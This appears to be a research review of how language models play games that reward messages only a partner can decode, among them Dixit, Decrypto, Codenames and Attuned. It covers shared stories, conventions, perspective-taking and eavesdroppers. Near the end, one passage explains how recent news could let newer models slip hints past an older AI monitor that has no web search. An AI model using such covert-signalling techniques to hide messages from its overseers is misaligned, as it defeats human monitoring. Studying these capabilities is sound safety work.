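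When the models were given only the rules, the share of their clues that were too specific ranged from 28% for Gemma to 93% for GLM-4.6V-Flash, a model from Zhipu AI. For people, it was 2%. The advice to use metaphors and allusions made every model's clues less specific. The models responded with metaphors, but cultural references appeared in only about 4% of their clues, compared with 43% of people's.

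Gemma's match with people on specificity is also less impressive than it looks. After getting the advice, Gemma wrote clues that the Gemini raters considered about right 98% of the time, compared with 97% for people. But the raters picked the correct card for 87% of Gemma's clues and only 34% of people's. If four independent voters did as well as the raters, they would split on about 43% of Gemma's clues and 80% of the people's. A clue can evidently sound ambiguous and still be easy to solve. This may explain how Gemma could match people here and yet give obvious clues half the time in the tournament. (The real gap is probably smaller. Human voters facing five cards found the right one 45% of the time, so the raters may have missed some references that people recognized.)

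### Why models describe the picture

Balepur and colleagues noticed the same difference in 2024 models. In games they played themselves against GPT-4o mini, the human players gave clues such as "Rapunzel" and "Marceline from Adventure Time", while models gave clues such as "Child reaching for the moon."

Models seem to lack the habit of looking for a story to use in a clue. Their training data certainly includes the story of Rapunzel, and the turkey clue shows that they can use a story when their instructions suggest it.

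Language models may also have trouble getting from a picture to an association. *CREATE* (2026) tested 11 models on puzzles in which the solver has to find one idea that connects several pictures. Only one model did better than the average person. Nearly a quarter of the models' wrong answers just described the pictures, compared with about 9% of people's. The models could solve simplified versions of the puzzles in words, but failed at the picture versions even when they had correctly identified the words the pictures stood for. If the same difficulty limits them in Dixit, their Dixit results may understate how well they could allude to things in a text-only conversation.

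References to popular culture would be a poor way to hide information from a machine. Hendrix and Spronck wrote a simple program that compared each clue with earlier clues and with Google results, without using the pictures. It found the right card 44.7% of the time, compared with 45.6% for human players.

### How far the figures apply to newer models

None of these studies included a frontier model from 2026. The models in the two tournaments date from 2025 or earlier. Kommers and colleagues tested small models, with between 9 and 35 billion weights. They ask whether Claude Fable 5 would make the same mistakes, and think that larger models could probably handle the task in its present form.

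The older results give mixed support for this. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer obvious clues than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than Claude Haiku 4.5. Mo and colleagues also tested a model with 72 billion weights, and it too was better at solving clues than at writing them. Among the small models, Qwen 3.8 performed almost the same as the earlier Qwen 3.5.

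Newer models are also better voters, which works against a storyteller who keeps describing the picture. If each of three voters solves a clue with probability 0.84, all three solve it 59% of the time, making it too obvious. This is about the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the voters improve to 0.95 and the clue stays the same, it is obvious 86% of the time. A new model could therefore write better clues than its predecessors and still score worse when playing against its peers. To test whether storytellers have improved, an experimenter would have to keep the same voters and change only the model that gives the clues.

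## Language models given stories that only some players know

In the tournament between models, a storyteller had no particular reason to expect one voter to understand a clue and another to miss it. Ahuja and colleagues supplied a reason in a second set of games by giving two of the four players the same ten short stories and telling each which other player had them. These two players were copies of one model, and their opponents were two Gemini 2.5 Flash players without the stories.

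The stories came from a research dataset called Tell Me A Story, which the instructions presented as a magazine. The instructions also suggested alluding to the stories in clues that the partner would understand and the other players would not, so the partners didn't have to think of this themselves. They still had to connect a card in their hand with one of the stories and write a clue that would identify the card only to someone who knew the story.

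### The spark coefficient

A storyteller can score without reaching the partner, since one lucky outsider is enough. Ahuja and colleagues therefore also calculated a spark coefficient, which measures how much more often two players solve each other's clues than the other players do. Call the partners A and B and the outsiders C and D, and let *R*(A→B) be the proportion of A's clues that B solves. The lift from A to B is B's success rate minus the average success rate of the outsiders:

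Lift(A→B) = *R*(A→B) − [*R*(A→C) + *R*(A→D)]/2

The spark coefficient is the average of the two partners' lifts:

Spark(A, B) = [Lift(A→B) + Lift(B→A)]/2

Suppose each partner gives ten clues. B solves eight of A's, while C solves six and D four, so the lift from A to B is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A solves seven of B's, while C and D solve six each, so the lift from B to A is 0.1. The spark coefficient is the average of the two lifts, 0.2. It would be 1 if the partners solved all of each other's clues and the outsiders solved none, and −1 if the outsiders solved them all and the partners none. Clues that everybody solves and clues that nobody solves both move the coefficient toward 0.

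A positive coefficient doesn't prove that the stories caused it. Two copies of GPT-5 may solve each other's clues more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash does because they make similar associations, or because GPT-5 is better at the game. If B solved 90% of A's clues without stories and the outsiders solved 80%, the lift would already be 0.1. Subtracting the coefficient for the same players without stories would correct for this, but Ahuja and colleagues tested the coefficient's significance only in games with stories. The share of obvious clues is better evidence, because they compared it between games with and without stories.

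### Fewer obvious clues, but still too many

When the partners had stories, the share of obvious clues fell by 30 to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fall of that size would take a model from 75% obvious clues, for example, to between 38% and 53%. Their scores as storytellers were still only about half the maximum. If the maximum was about 11 points a game, as in the tournament, they scored roughly 5.5, less than empty clues would earn from voters who choose at random.

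A common mistake was to allude to a story in a clue that anyone could solve without knowing the story. In one unsuccessful clue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Fred says we're making good time, despite the jellyfish." An outsider doesn't know who Fred is, but can look for a jellyfish. In another, GPT-5 wrote "Three beacons should be enough", and an outsider can look for three lights. The turkey clue mentions nothing that an outsider could look for.

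To avoid this mistake, a sender has to check that the partner can identify the card using the story and that the outsider can't identify it without the story. The models often made the first check but not the second. In the formula that Lupu and colleagues use for their word game, this amounts to accounting for the partner's chance of understanding and neglecting the eavesdropper's.

### Attuned, a game about points on a scale

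Ahuja and colleagues also gave stories to teams in a game they call Attuned, which follows the rules of the party game Wavelength. Each of the two teams consisted of two copies of one model, with ten stories that the other team didn't have. The sender sees a scale, such as "ephemeral" to "permanent", and a random target between 0 and 100, and gives a clue to where the target lies. The sender's teammate and the other team then each guess the number. The closer team gets 4 points if its guess is within 2.5 of the target, 3 if within 7.5 and 2 if within 12.5. The first team to reach 20 wins. Six models played 105 games.

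The researchers counted how often the sender's own team made the closer guess and scored at least 2 points. The rate ranged from 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 37% for Claude Haiku 4.5. They interpret this to mean that the models succeeded in speaking selectively to a teammate about a third of the time.

Even that may be too generous, because the sender's team would come closer in half of all rounds, apart from ties, if the stories gave it no advantage. If the closer guess falls within 12.5 of the target in two thirds of rounds, the sender's team would make that guess in 33% of rounds by luck alone. To show that the clues were selective, the researchers would need to compare this figure with how often the other team made the closer guess.

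Stories are also less useful in this game than in the picture game. A teammate can use a story to work out which grudge the sender has in mind, but not whether the grudge belongs at 70 or at 90. An outsider who learns nothing from the clue can guess 50, which is within 12.5 of a quarter of all possible targets. Ahuja and colleagues observed that senders mostly went wrong by misjudging where a teammate would place the clue, and less often by failing to find a link to the stories.

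### When nobody says who knows the stories

In both games so far, the instructions told the partners who shared their stories. In a further experiment with the picture game, the partners who shared the stories were two different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't know them. The instructions named the partner in only some games. The models could remember the last three rounds, which gave them a chance to work out from clues and votes who else knew the stories.

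To find out which clues used a story, Ahuja and colleagues asked the models to name any story they had alluded to. They also searched each model's reasoning, the text it produces before answering, for signs of "awareness", meaning that the model knew or had inferred that the other player shared the stories.

| Model | Partner named? | Clues that used a story | Awareness | Points as storyteller | Total score |
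|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 | 26.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro kept alluding to the stories when it wasn't told who its partner was, and it scored slightly higher as a storyteller than before. The increase, one more successful clue in every five games, could be chance. Not knowing the partner need not lower the score, because an allusion can work even if the sender has no idea who will understand it. GPT-5 still had the stories in its prompt and could recognize a reference to them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash could not.

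Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the stories influenced Gemini's clues without Gemini realizing why this was useful. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the player as a fan who loved the stories. A model playing a fan might well quote its favorite stories to anyone. The request to name any story behind a clue may also have prompted it to use one.

GPT-5 behaved very differently. The number of its clues that used stories fell to 22% of the earlier count, and its score as a storyteller fell to 25% of the earlier score. Because the two declines were so similar, nearly all its successes may have come from allusions.

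GPT-5 would probably have scored higher if it had kept using allusions, whatever probability it assigned to the other players knowing the story. In the earlier calculation, an allusion was the better choice even when the sender put the probability that the partner knew the story at only 10%. GPT-5's low score is therefore partly due to poor choices under uncertainty, even if its uncertainty was justified.

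### Did the models fail to infer it?

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer that they share a background with another player. Their results fit this conclusion, but the experiment gave the models little reason to make the inference.

The version of the instructions without the partner's name also left out the advice to allude to the stories, and it warned that the stories were "relatively niche" and that other players might not know them. GPT-5 may have stopped using stories because of the missing advice or the new warning. By Keysar's standard for experiments on common ground, the researchers should have kept the advice the same and changed only what the models knew about each other.

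Three rounds of memory also provide little evidence. If players take turns as storyteller, a player whose turn has come can remember one of its own earlier clues in a three-player game and none in a four-player game. In the earlier example, seeing a listener solve one allusion raised the probability that the listener knew the story from 0.10 to only 0.29, so a model that did not conclude from such evidence that its partner had the stories was not making a mistake.

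The content of the partner's clues was potentially much stronger evidence, especially for GPT-5, because Gemini alluded to the stories in 83% of its clues. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a clue from a player who didn't know the stories would seem to match one of them. Coincidences are likely because ten stories contain a lot of material. If 10% of such clues seemed to match, one allusion by Gemini would raise the probability that it knew the stories from 0.10 to 0.48. If only 1% did, the probability would rise to 0.90.

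Gemini had less evidence to notice, since GPT-5 rarely alluded to anything. GPT-5 showed signs of awareness twice as often as Gemini, as we would expect if the models responded to this evidence at all. But GPT-5's rate was still only 10%, which is very low for a player that kept seeing references to stories in its own instructions. This low rate is the best support for the researchers' conclusion.

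Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge problems with the measure of awareness. OpenAI provides only a summary of GPT-5's reasoning. Gemini's reasoning was available in full, but a model's reasoning text may not reflect everything that affects its answer. When the partner was named, a model could score high by repeating its instructions, so the high figures in that case don't show that the measure would detect an inference.

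Models can also represent more than they report. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple linear models, called probes, to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's secret card or strategy, from the internal states of three open-weight models. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to the same question. The models often did not use the information that the probes found. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on this information would have improved the results in about 95% of games.

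This complicates Ahuja and colleagues' explanation of their findings, which draws on Lewis's distinction between having a reason to believe something and actually believing it. On their account, the clues and votes gave the models reasons to believe that the stories were shared, but a model forms that belief only if it has enough computing effort to spare for the inference. They suggest testing this by varying the amount of reasoning. The probe results also suggest a gap between representing something and acting on it, so a model could have represented that its partner knew the stories and still chosen a literal clue.

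A more direct test would be to ask every player, after each round, how likely it is that each of the others knows the stories, and to compare the answers with those from games in which no other player knows them. If the answers were the same in both kinds of game, the models would have inferred nothing about who knows the stories.

Models can make a similar inference when asked. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had them play The Chameleon, in which every player but one knows which of 16 listed words is secret. Each player says one word, and then they all vote on who doesn't know the secret. In games with four GPT-5 players, the group identified the right player 64% of the time, whereas always voting for the same seat would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-5 can therefore judge from very short messages who lacks a piece of background,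 at least when it knows that exactly one player lacks it.

The players' revealing hints made this easy. An outsider who is caught can still win by guessing the secret word, and the GPT-5 outsiders did so every time, so the insiders won no games. They could have won 23% of games by giving uninformative hints and voting for a fixed seat. Telling the models to be more secretive often had little effect, but directly adjusting their internal states worked. Karabag and colleagues think models have some internal grasp of how to conceal information but misjudge how much they reveal to others, which could also explain the story clues that gave the card away.

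*SNEAK* (2026) turns the same game into a benchmark in which a model sends a hint and other models simulate an ally and an outsider. It tests whether the sender can speak selectively, but not whether it can work out who knows the word.

### Later evidence with newer models

Newer models readily use what they share with another agent, even if nobody has told them the other agent exists. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a store of notes and told them it was for their own convenience. When an agent listed the entries and saw one by another agent, it went on to read one by another agent in 213 of 215 runs, and in 280 of 286 runs of a second implementation.

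Nearly every agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra listed the store again after its partner had written to it when the instructions said to check again, but none did without that line. These counts show that agents read each other's notes, but not what they concluded about who had written them. Like Gemini with its stories, an agent could benefit from a shared background without thinking about who shared it.

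Models can also make the opposite mistake and rely on a shared understanding that doesn't exist. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a two-player game in which the players share all gains and losses. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, or she can give up nothing and signal to him by leaving a light off or turning it on. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

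The game does not define whether the light means a cat or a dog. If *q* is the probability that Bob reads the signal as Alice intends, and he always guesses, she can expect 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) from using the light and is certain to get 5 from removing the wall, so she should use the light only if *q* is above 0.75. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" would usually mean the cat, while GPT-5.2 reasoned that it naturally meant the dog.

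Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical copy of themselves. A model that always chose the same meaning for the light could have earned the full 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. GPT-5.2 seems to have assumed that its copy would understand, without checking whether it was following any rule that a copy could share.

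Models seemed not to take their shared background into account in the picture game, and in the game with the light they behaved as though they had a shared convention when they had none. Both errors concern what a partner can be expected to understand, and it isn't clear that more reasoning corrects them. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, while Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

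### Building common ground over repeated rounds

The players in the picture game were given a shared background, but two agents can also build one by talking. For example, when people refer to the same figures repeatedly, their descriptions shrink to a few words.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 89 pairs on such a task. Of these, 32 were pairs of people, 18 were pairs of GPT-5.2 copies, and 39 were mixed. In each pair, a director described 12 baskets in order and a matcher picked them out from a set of 16. They could type as many messages as they liked, and they did the task four times with the same baskets. The researchers turned off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning so that it could reply quickly, but still prompted it to reason step by step before each message or move.

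In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used ten tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. Each pair went through the set five times. On each turn, the director sent one description, the matcher chose a picture, and both then learned whether the choice was right. They swapped roles after every picture. The model was GPT-5 with a low level of reasoning.

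| Study | Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Two people | 80% | Over 90% | Became shorter |
| Zeng and colleagues | Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 92% | 77% | Stayed long |
| Jones and colleagues | Two people | 81% | 93% | From 20 words to 6 |
| Jones and colleagues | Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | From 58 words to 56 |
| Jones and colleagues | A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 words at the end |

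The two studies had similar findings about people and about the length of the models' descriptions, but differed on whether two copies of a model improve with practice. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 sometimes added new details to a description that had already worked, or began describing the baskets in the wrong order. People following its directions fared worst, with accuracy falling by about 15 percentage points a round.

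The lack of built-in reasoning may account for part of the disagreement. When Zeng and colleagues turned this reasoning on, accuracy in the last round was 92% at the low and medium levels and 100% at the high level. They still saw no sign of common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But these pairs started at 92% or higher, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers ran each condition no more than twice. The feedback after every picture may also have helped the pairs in the study by Jones and colleagues.

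The copies of GPT-5 seem to have used that feedback, since they kept more of a previous description if it had led to the right picture than if it hadn't. The players of the picture game seemed to ignore the same kind of evidence about whether a listener had understood. Using it doesn't require any belief about what the listener knows, because a rule of repeating whatever worked would have the same effect. GPT-5 showed no clear sign of following such a rule when its partner was a person.

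Two copies may also come to use the same words without learning anything from each other. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested this with 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies and recordings of 42 pairs of people, all describing tangrams. They made artificial pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from another that covered the same figure at about the same stage of the game. Both speakers in an artificial pair had experience of the figure but had never talked to each other. If speakers pick up words from their partners, real pairs should share more vocabulary than artificial ones.

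In real conversations between people, about one in five turns contained a word or phrase the pair had in common, and the odds of this were nearly seven times as high as in artificial pairs. For copies of GPT-5, the figure was 98% in both real and artificial pairs, so they used the same words whether or not they had any history together.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks because GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's. Two descriptions of the same figure will almost always share something when one is about 60 words long, so this measure was unlikely to detect words that a pair had developed together. The GPT-5 pairs also referred to each figure less than twice on average, while people did so almost four times. Wang and colleagues did find a modest difference between real and artificial pairs when they counted how much shared material each round contained.

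The copies in the study by Jones and colleagues can't have relied on similar associations alone, since they chose the right picture only 56% of the time at first and had to learn something from the game to reach 99%. But starting from the same model did help. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the last round, and pairs of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8% or 63%, depending on which model was the director.

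Long descriptions are a poor basis for private messages because they give an outsider almost all the information the partner gets. Models use them partly because they face no penalty for length. According to Jones and colleagues, *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) found that models formed conventions with human listeners after training that rewarded both success and brevity, but not without such training.

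Jones and colleagues got pairs of GPT-5 copies to write messages about as short as people's just by instructing them to use comparisons and shorten their descriptions over time. The copies' accuracy stayed very high. One description began with a leaping dancer and a list of triangles, and was eventually shortened to "leaping dancer". Jones and colleagues didn't test whether a third copy that had missed the earlier rounds would have known which figure this meant.

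## A word game with an eavesdropper

In the board game Decrypto, the outsider hears every message and then learns the code it stood for, but never sees the secret words. Lupu and colleagues turned the game into a test for language models. The hint "fusion" for "star" is from their example.

Alice, the sender, and Bob, her partner, can both see four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same throughout the game. Eve, the eavesdropper, can't see them. A turn goes like this:

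1. Alice draws a code of three different digits, such as 4-1-3, that hasn't come up before.
2. She gives three hints that everyone hears, one for the keyword at each digit, in the order of the code.
3. Bob and Eve each guess the code independently.
4. All three players see the code and both guesses.

Alice and Bob lose as soon as Bob has guessed wrong twice or Eve has guessed right twice. They win if they get through eight turns. Hints must refer to what a keyword means, not how it is spelled or pronounced, and rely on public information. This excludes personal jokes, so the keywords are the only background that the rules make private to Alice and Bob.

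On the first turn there are 24 possible codes, and Eve can't tell which number goes with which hint. She will be right one time in 24, whatever Alice says, so even "aircraft" would be a safe hint for "plane" on that turn. But once she has seen the code, Eve knows that keyword 4 has something to do with aircraft, and she can match any later hint about flying to it. A sender who thinks only about the current turn therefore has no reason to be subtle on the first one.

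Small risks also add up over eight turns. If Eve has a 20% chance of intercepting each code and Bob has a 10% chance of misreading it, Alice and Bob will win about 41% of their games, assuming the chances are independent. If Eve's chance of intercepting each code is 52%, they will win fewer than 3% even if Bob never makes a mistake.

### One turn

Lupu and colleagues invite their readers to play as Bob. The keywords are (1) star, (2) jazz, (3) thunder and (4) plane, and the hints are "two", "clone" and "AC/DC".

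The code is 4-1-3. A plane in geometry has two dimensions. Programmers can "clone" or "star" a project on the website GitHub. AC/DC is a rock band whose song "Thunderstruck" begins with people chanting "thunder".

The researchers chose these hints for people likely to read their paper, many of whom know some geometry and use GitHub. They expected other readers to connect "clone" to "star" through the clone troopers in *Star Wars*. A second association like this helps Bob much more than Eve, because both associations lead to a word that only he can see. In the picture game, the outsiders could see the turkey card, so a second association with it would have helped them too.

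Eve benefits when a hint resembles earlier ones. In another of the paper's examples, the code is 2-3-4 and the hints are "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". If Eve had already heard these, "AC/DC" might remind her of "bass" and lead her to connect it wrongly with keyword 2. Bob could make the same mistake, since a band also fits "jazz". Even after solving the other two hints, he would have to consider whether Alice would choose a rock band to suggest jazz.

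### Partners with the same associations

To find out how well two players could do if they associated words in exactly the same way, Lupu and colleagues wrote simple programs that use word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers learned from a large body of text, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers used two embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec, which were trained on different texts.

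For each keyword, the program playing Alice finds the *K* most similar words in a list of 5,696 common nouns. It discards any that are more similar to another keyword and picks one of the rest at random. The program playing Bob matches each hint to the most similar keyword. If both use the same embedding, Bob always picks the right keyword, because Alice has already made the same comparison.

The larger *K* is, the more remote the hints can be. When *K* is small, players with different embeddings understand each other well, but Eve can intercept their hints more easily. A large *K* makes pairs that share an embedding very strong, but once it is above 128, most of the mixed pairs' games end in miscommunication. For example, "oil" is the 50th most similar noun to "fire" in GloVe, so Alice might use it as a hint when *K* is 50, but in Word2Vec it isn't among the first thousand.

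With *K* set to 16, the programs played well with each other and outperformed all four language models in the main comparison. Of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did best when playing with and against other language models. The programs did poorly when their partner was a language model.

A shared way of associating words makes remote hints reliable, but it would not keep them private from an outsider who made the same associations. Suppose Eve had the same embedding, knew Alice's rule and had the list of 680 words from which the game draws its keywords. With *K* at 128, any one hint would fit about 2% of those words by chance. After one hint for a digit, Eve would have about 15 wrong candidates left, and after two she would usually have none. This assumes that similarities are spread evenly, and in practice she would probably need more hints. The Eve program in the paper instead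 only compared new hints with the average of the old ones.

Language models did not noticeably benefit from playing with a partner of the same kind. In one game, the keywords were "mother", "cell", "fort" and "device". Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the hint "biology" for "cell", and another copy took it to mean "mother". The embedding program avoids such mistakes by comparing each hint with all four keywords before using it. Two copies with identical associations can still misunderstand each other if the sender chooses "biology" because "cell" suggests it, without checking which keyword "biology" suggests most strongly.

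### Obvious hints

The models lost most of their games because Eve could easily guess what they meant. In one game, Llama 3.1 8B had already used "steed", "charger" and "mount" as hints for "horse", and "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence" for "house". When it was one interception away from defeat, it added "beast" and "shelter". The new hints were so close in meaning to the old ones that Eve could still guess what they referred to. The larger Llama 3.1 70B once tried to make its hints subtler by replacing "bee" with "nectar" as a hint for "honey".

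The instructions may have encouraged this, since they included a worked example in which the sender follows "heat" with "flame" as hints for "fire". But human players given the same instructions did much better. Lupu and colleagues also tried 625 combinations of differently worded prompts on two Llama models, and the wording had little effect on how long the games lasted.

### People and models in the same seat

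Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replayed each game three times per model, putting the model in Bob's seat and keeping the human Alice's hints and Eve's guesses the same.

| Player in Bob's seat | Wrong guesses in ten games | Average turns per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original human partners | 11 | 6.9 | 40% |
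| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.7 | 6.6 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 5.5 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 5.2 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 3.0 | 0% |
| GloVe program | 20 | 3.1 | 0% |

Claude misread the hints only slightly more often than people did, in about 19% of turns compared with 16%, but it won a much smaller share of its games. People won four games out of ten and Claude won five out of 30, so luck may explain much of the difference. The replays also put the models at a disadvantage, because a recorded Alice could not adapt to her partner's mistakes as a live one could. The gap between people and the other models is too large to explain in this way.

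The researchers also replayed the games with different models as Eve. The human teams would have won about 47% of games against Llama 3.1 70B, but only 20% against Claude 3.7 or DeepSeek-R1, though the paper elsewhere gives 33% for the strongest eavesdroppers. These figures may be too low, because people who knew they faced a better eavesdropper might have chosen more careful hints. Still, teams of language models rarely survived, and Lupu and colleagues found that models were much weaker at giving hints than at intercepting them.

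All of these scores are out of date. Claude 3.7 came out in early 2025, and Anthropic and its competitors have since released several generations of stronger models.

### Predicting what the eavesdropper will guess

To choose a safe hint, Alice has to judge how Eve will interpret it. Lupu and colleagues tested this by having Alice give her hints and then predict Eve's guess. Eve intercepted about 52% of the codes, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn.

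This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Alice had to predict Eve's guess by naming a single code, so her best choice was the code Eve was most likely to guess. If Eve has a 52% chance of guessing the right code on every turn, the right code is always the best prediction. Even with a perfect understanding of Eve, Alice could therefore predict an interception every time.

In one game, the keywords were "hill", "library", "material" and "marriage", and Alice's first hints were "slope", "ceremony" and "fabric". Eve had no earlier hints to go on, so she could only guess at random. But in its written reasoning, Claude 3.7 listed the four keywords among the things Eve knew, then matched each hint to its keyword, as Bob would. OpenAI's o1 made the same mistake with similar hints. Llama 3.1 70B correctly reasoned that Eve's guess would be more or less random.

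The researchers then told o1 explicitly that Eve did not know the keywords. It accepted this, but reasoned that the hints "mound", "union" and "fabric" might still lead her to "hill", "marriage" and "material". That was plausible, but o1 then assumed she would turn these words into the digits 1, 4 and 3, although she could not work out from the hints how the keywords were numbered.

In both cases, the model failed to separate its own information from Eve's. It used the keywords to work out the answer and then attributed that answer to Eve, when it needed to work out what the hints would mean to someone who had never seen the keywords. Telling o1 that Eve lacked the keywords didn't help, because o1 could repeat that fact and still use the keywords in the next step.

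Lupu and colleagues see a second failure here, arguing that a model that expects Eve to guess the code should have chosen different hints. But if the model believes that Eve can see the keywords, Alice has no good hint to choose, because Eve would know everything Bob knows and any hint clear enough for him would be clear enough for her. This belief could also explain why models give such obvious hints, although the researchers asked for the prediction only after Alice had spoken, so she may not have believed this when she chose the hints.

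Another of their tests adapts an experiment in which a child opens a box of Smarties and finds pencils inside. The child then has to say what they had expected to find, or what another child would expect. Young children often answer "pencils". In the Decrypto version, Eve guesses the keywords. The researchers then reveal the real ones and ask what she had thought they were, or what a second eavesdropper would think.

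Most models usually passed the easy version, in which any answer except the real keywords is correct. Every model scored 10% or less on the hard version, in which the answer has to match Eve's original guess. Eve had no record of that guess because it came from a separate prompt. A person who couldn't remember their guess might fail too, so this is more a test of consistency than of understanding other minds. In a summary for general readers, Lupu and colleagues compare the models' difficulties to those of children under five. The comparison fits the mistakes about what Eve knows better than it fits the Smarties test results, since most models could do the part of that test that young children find hard.

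### Perspective-taking in later studies

Researchers later found similar mistakes in other games. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tested models on a game in which two players with different knowledge have to coordinate. Models failed most often because they lost track of what the other player knew, and they often chose the word related to themselves. But in many cases, a model tracked what both players knew and the players still failed to coordinate.

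*Sanzaru* (2026) studied teams of agents that differ in what they can perceive and communicate. All but 18 of 771 lost games contained at least one of five types of mistake about a teammate's perspective. One type, involving ungrounded references, appeared in 13% of losses by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and in at least 48% of losses by every other model. The mistakes didn't necessarily cause the losses. To tell how much they matter, we would also need to know how often they occur in games that teams win.

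Training can improve play in Decrypto a little. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to predict a partner's internal states. During training, a copy of the model played the partner and reasoned in text. The researchers took ten samples of the copy's internal states as it reasoned, and trained the model to produce similar states from its own point of view. When playing, the model makes this prediction before it starts to reason.

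| Qwen3-8B | Games won as Bob | Games won as Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.4% | 87.4% |
| Prompted to consider the other players | 12.8% | 88.2% |
| Trained to describe the partner's thoughts in words | 13.6% | 93.0% |
| Trained to predict the partner's internal states | 14.8% | 93.5% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 games, which is enough to show that the last method beats no training but not that it beats training in words. The gains for Bob may be small because the untrained model still played Alice. Training can help Bob misread fewer hints, but it can't stop Alice from giving hints that Eve understands. Training the model to play Alice would better test whether it can learn to speak selectively.

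More training on theory of mind doesn't always help. Lupu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on stories about people's beliefs, and it did worse than the original model in both the Bob and Eve roles.

### News that an older model hasn't heard

Under Decrypto's rule about public information, players can still share some private background, such as news that an older model hasn't learned. In an example from Lupu and colleagues, a politician's name could stand for "plane" because of a recent story. The story is public, but an older model playing Eve was trained before it came out.

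The advantage could last for several turns. If Alice first hinted at "plane" with the politician's name and later with the name of a town from the same story, an Eve who knew the story would connect the two hints at once. An older Eve would see no connection, even after learning that the first hint meant keyword 4.

This background is hidden only from older listeners. Bob's training data has to be recent enough to include the story, so any other model trained at about the same time can understand the hint too. An eavesdropper with web search could also find the story, although it would first have to pick out the name as worth searching for. If a developer used an older model without web access to monitor newer ones, the monitor would have neither the story in its training data nor a way to look it up.

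### Codenames

Codenames is a similar game without the secrecy. Two teams face 25 words, and only the clue-giver on each team knows which words belong to which team. The clue-giver says one word and a number, and a teammate picks the words that seem to fit. A good clue suggests several of the team's words and none of the others, but it doesn't matter if the opponents understand it.

*Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2024) describes the same pattern with embeddings as in Decrypto. Earlier programs had made no mistakes with a partner that used the same embedding, but did worse with a different one. The 2024 language models couldn't beat such matched pairs, but changing partners lowered their performance much less. They seem to rely on widely shared associations, which helps them work with unfamiliar partners but makes it harder to hide a meaning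 from an eavesdropper.

People's associations depend partly on their background. According to *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), Omar Shaikh and colleagues collected 794 games of a two-player version of Codenames from 153 people, along with information about each player's social and cultural background. Using this information improved predictions of both the clues people gave and the words they picked. A sender who knows a partner's background could in principle use it to choose clues, even if they share no particular story.

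Later Codenames results are less informative about how well models judge a listener. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a 2025 contest in which 339 of the 879 Codenames games in the final stage (39%) included an illegal clue that gave away a hidden word. In the first stage, 85% of games had errors. Many entries were small models, and these errors are mainly failures to follow the rules.

In the word game Connections, the eavesdropper is the setter, who chooses a word. The other two players exchange clues, which the setter can block by working them out. *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents* (2026) tested GPT-4o in all three roles. When the word was "kaleidoscope", the setter blocked seven of eight clues and the guesser got the other one wrong. An obvious association such as "sun" and "moon" is as easy for the setter to work out as it is for the partner. If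 the guesser and the setter each solve a clue independently with the same probability, the chance that only the guesser solves it is at most 25%.

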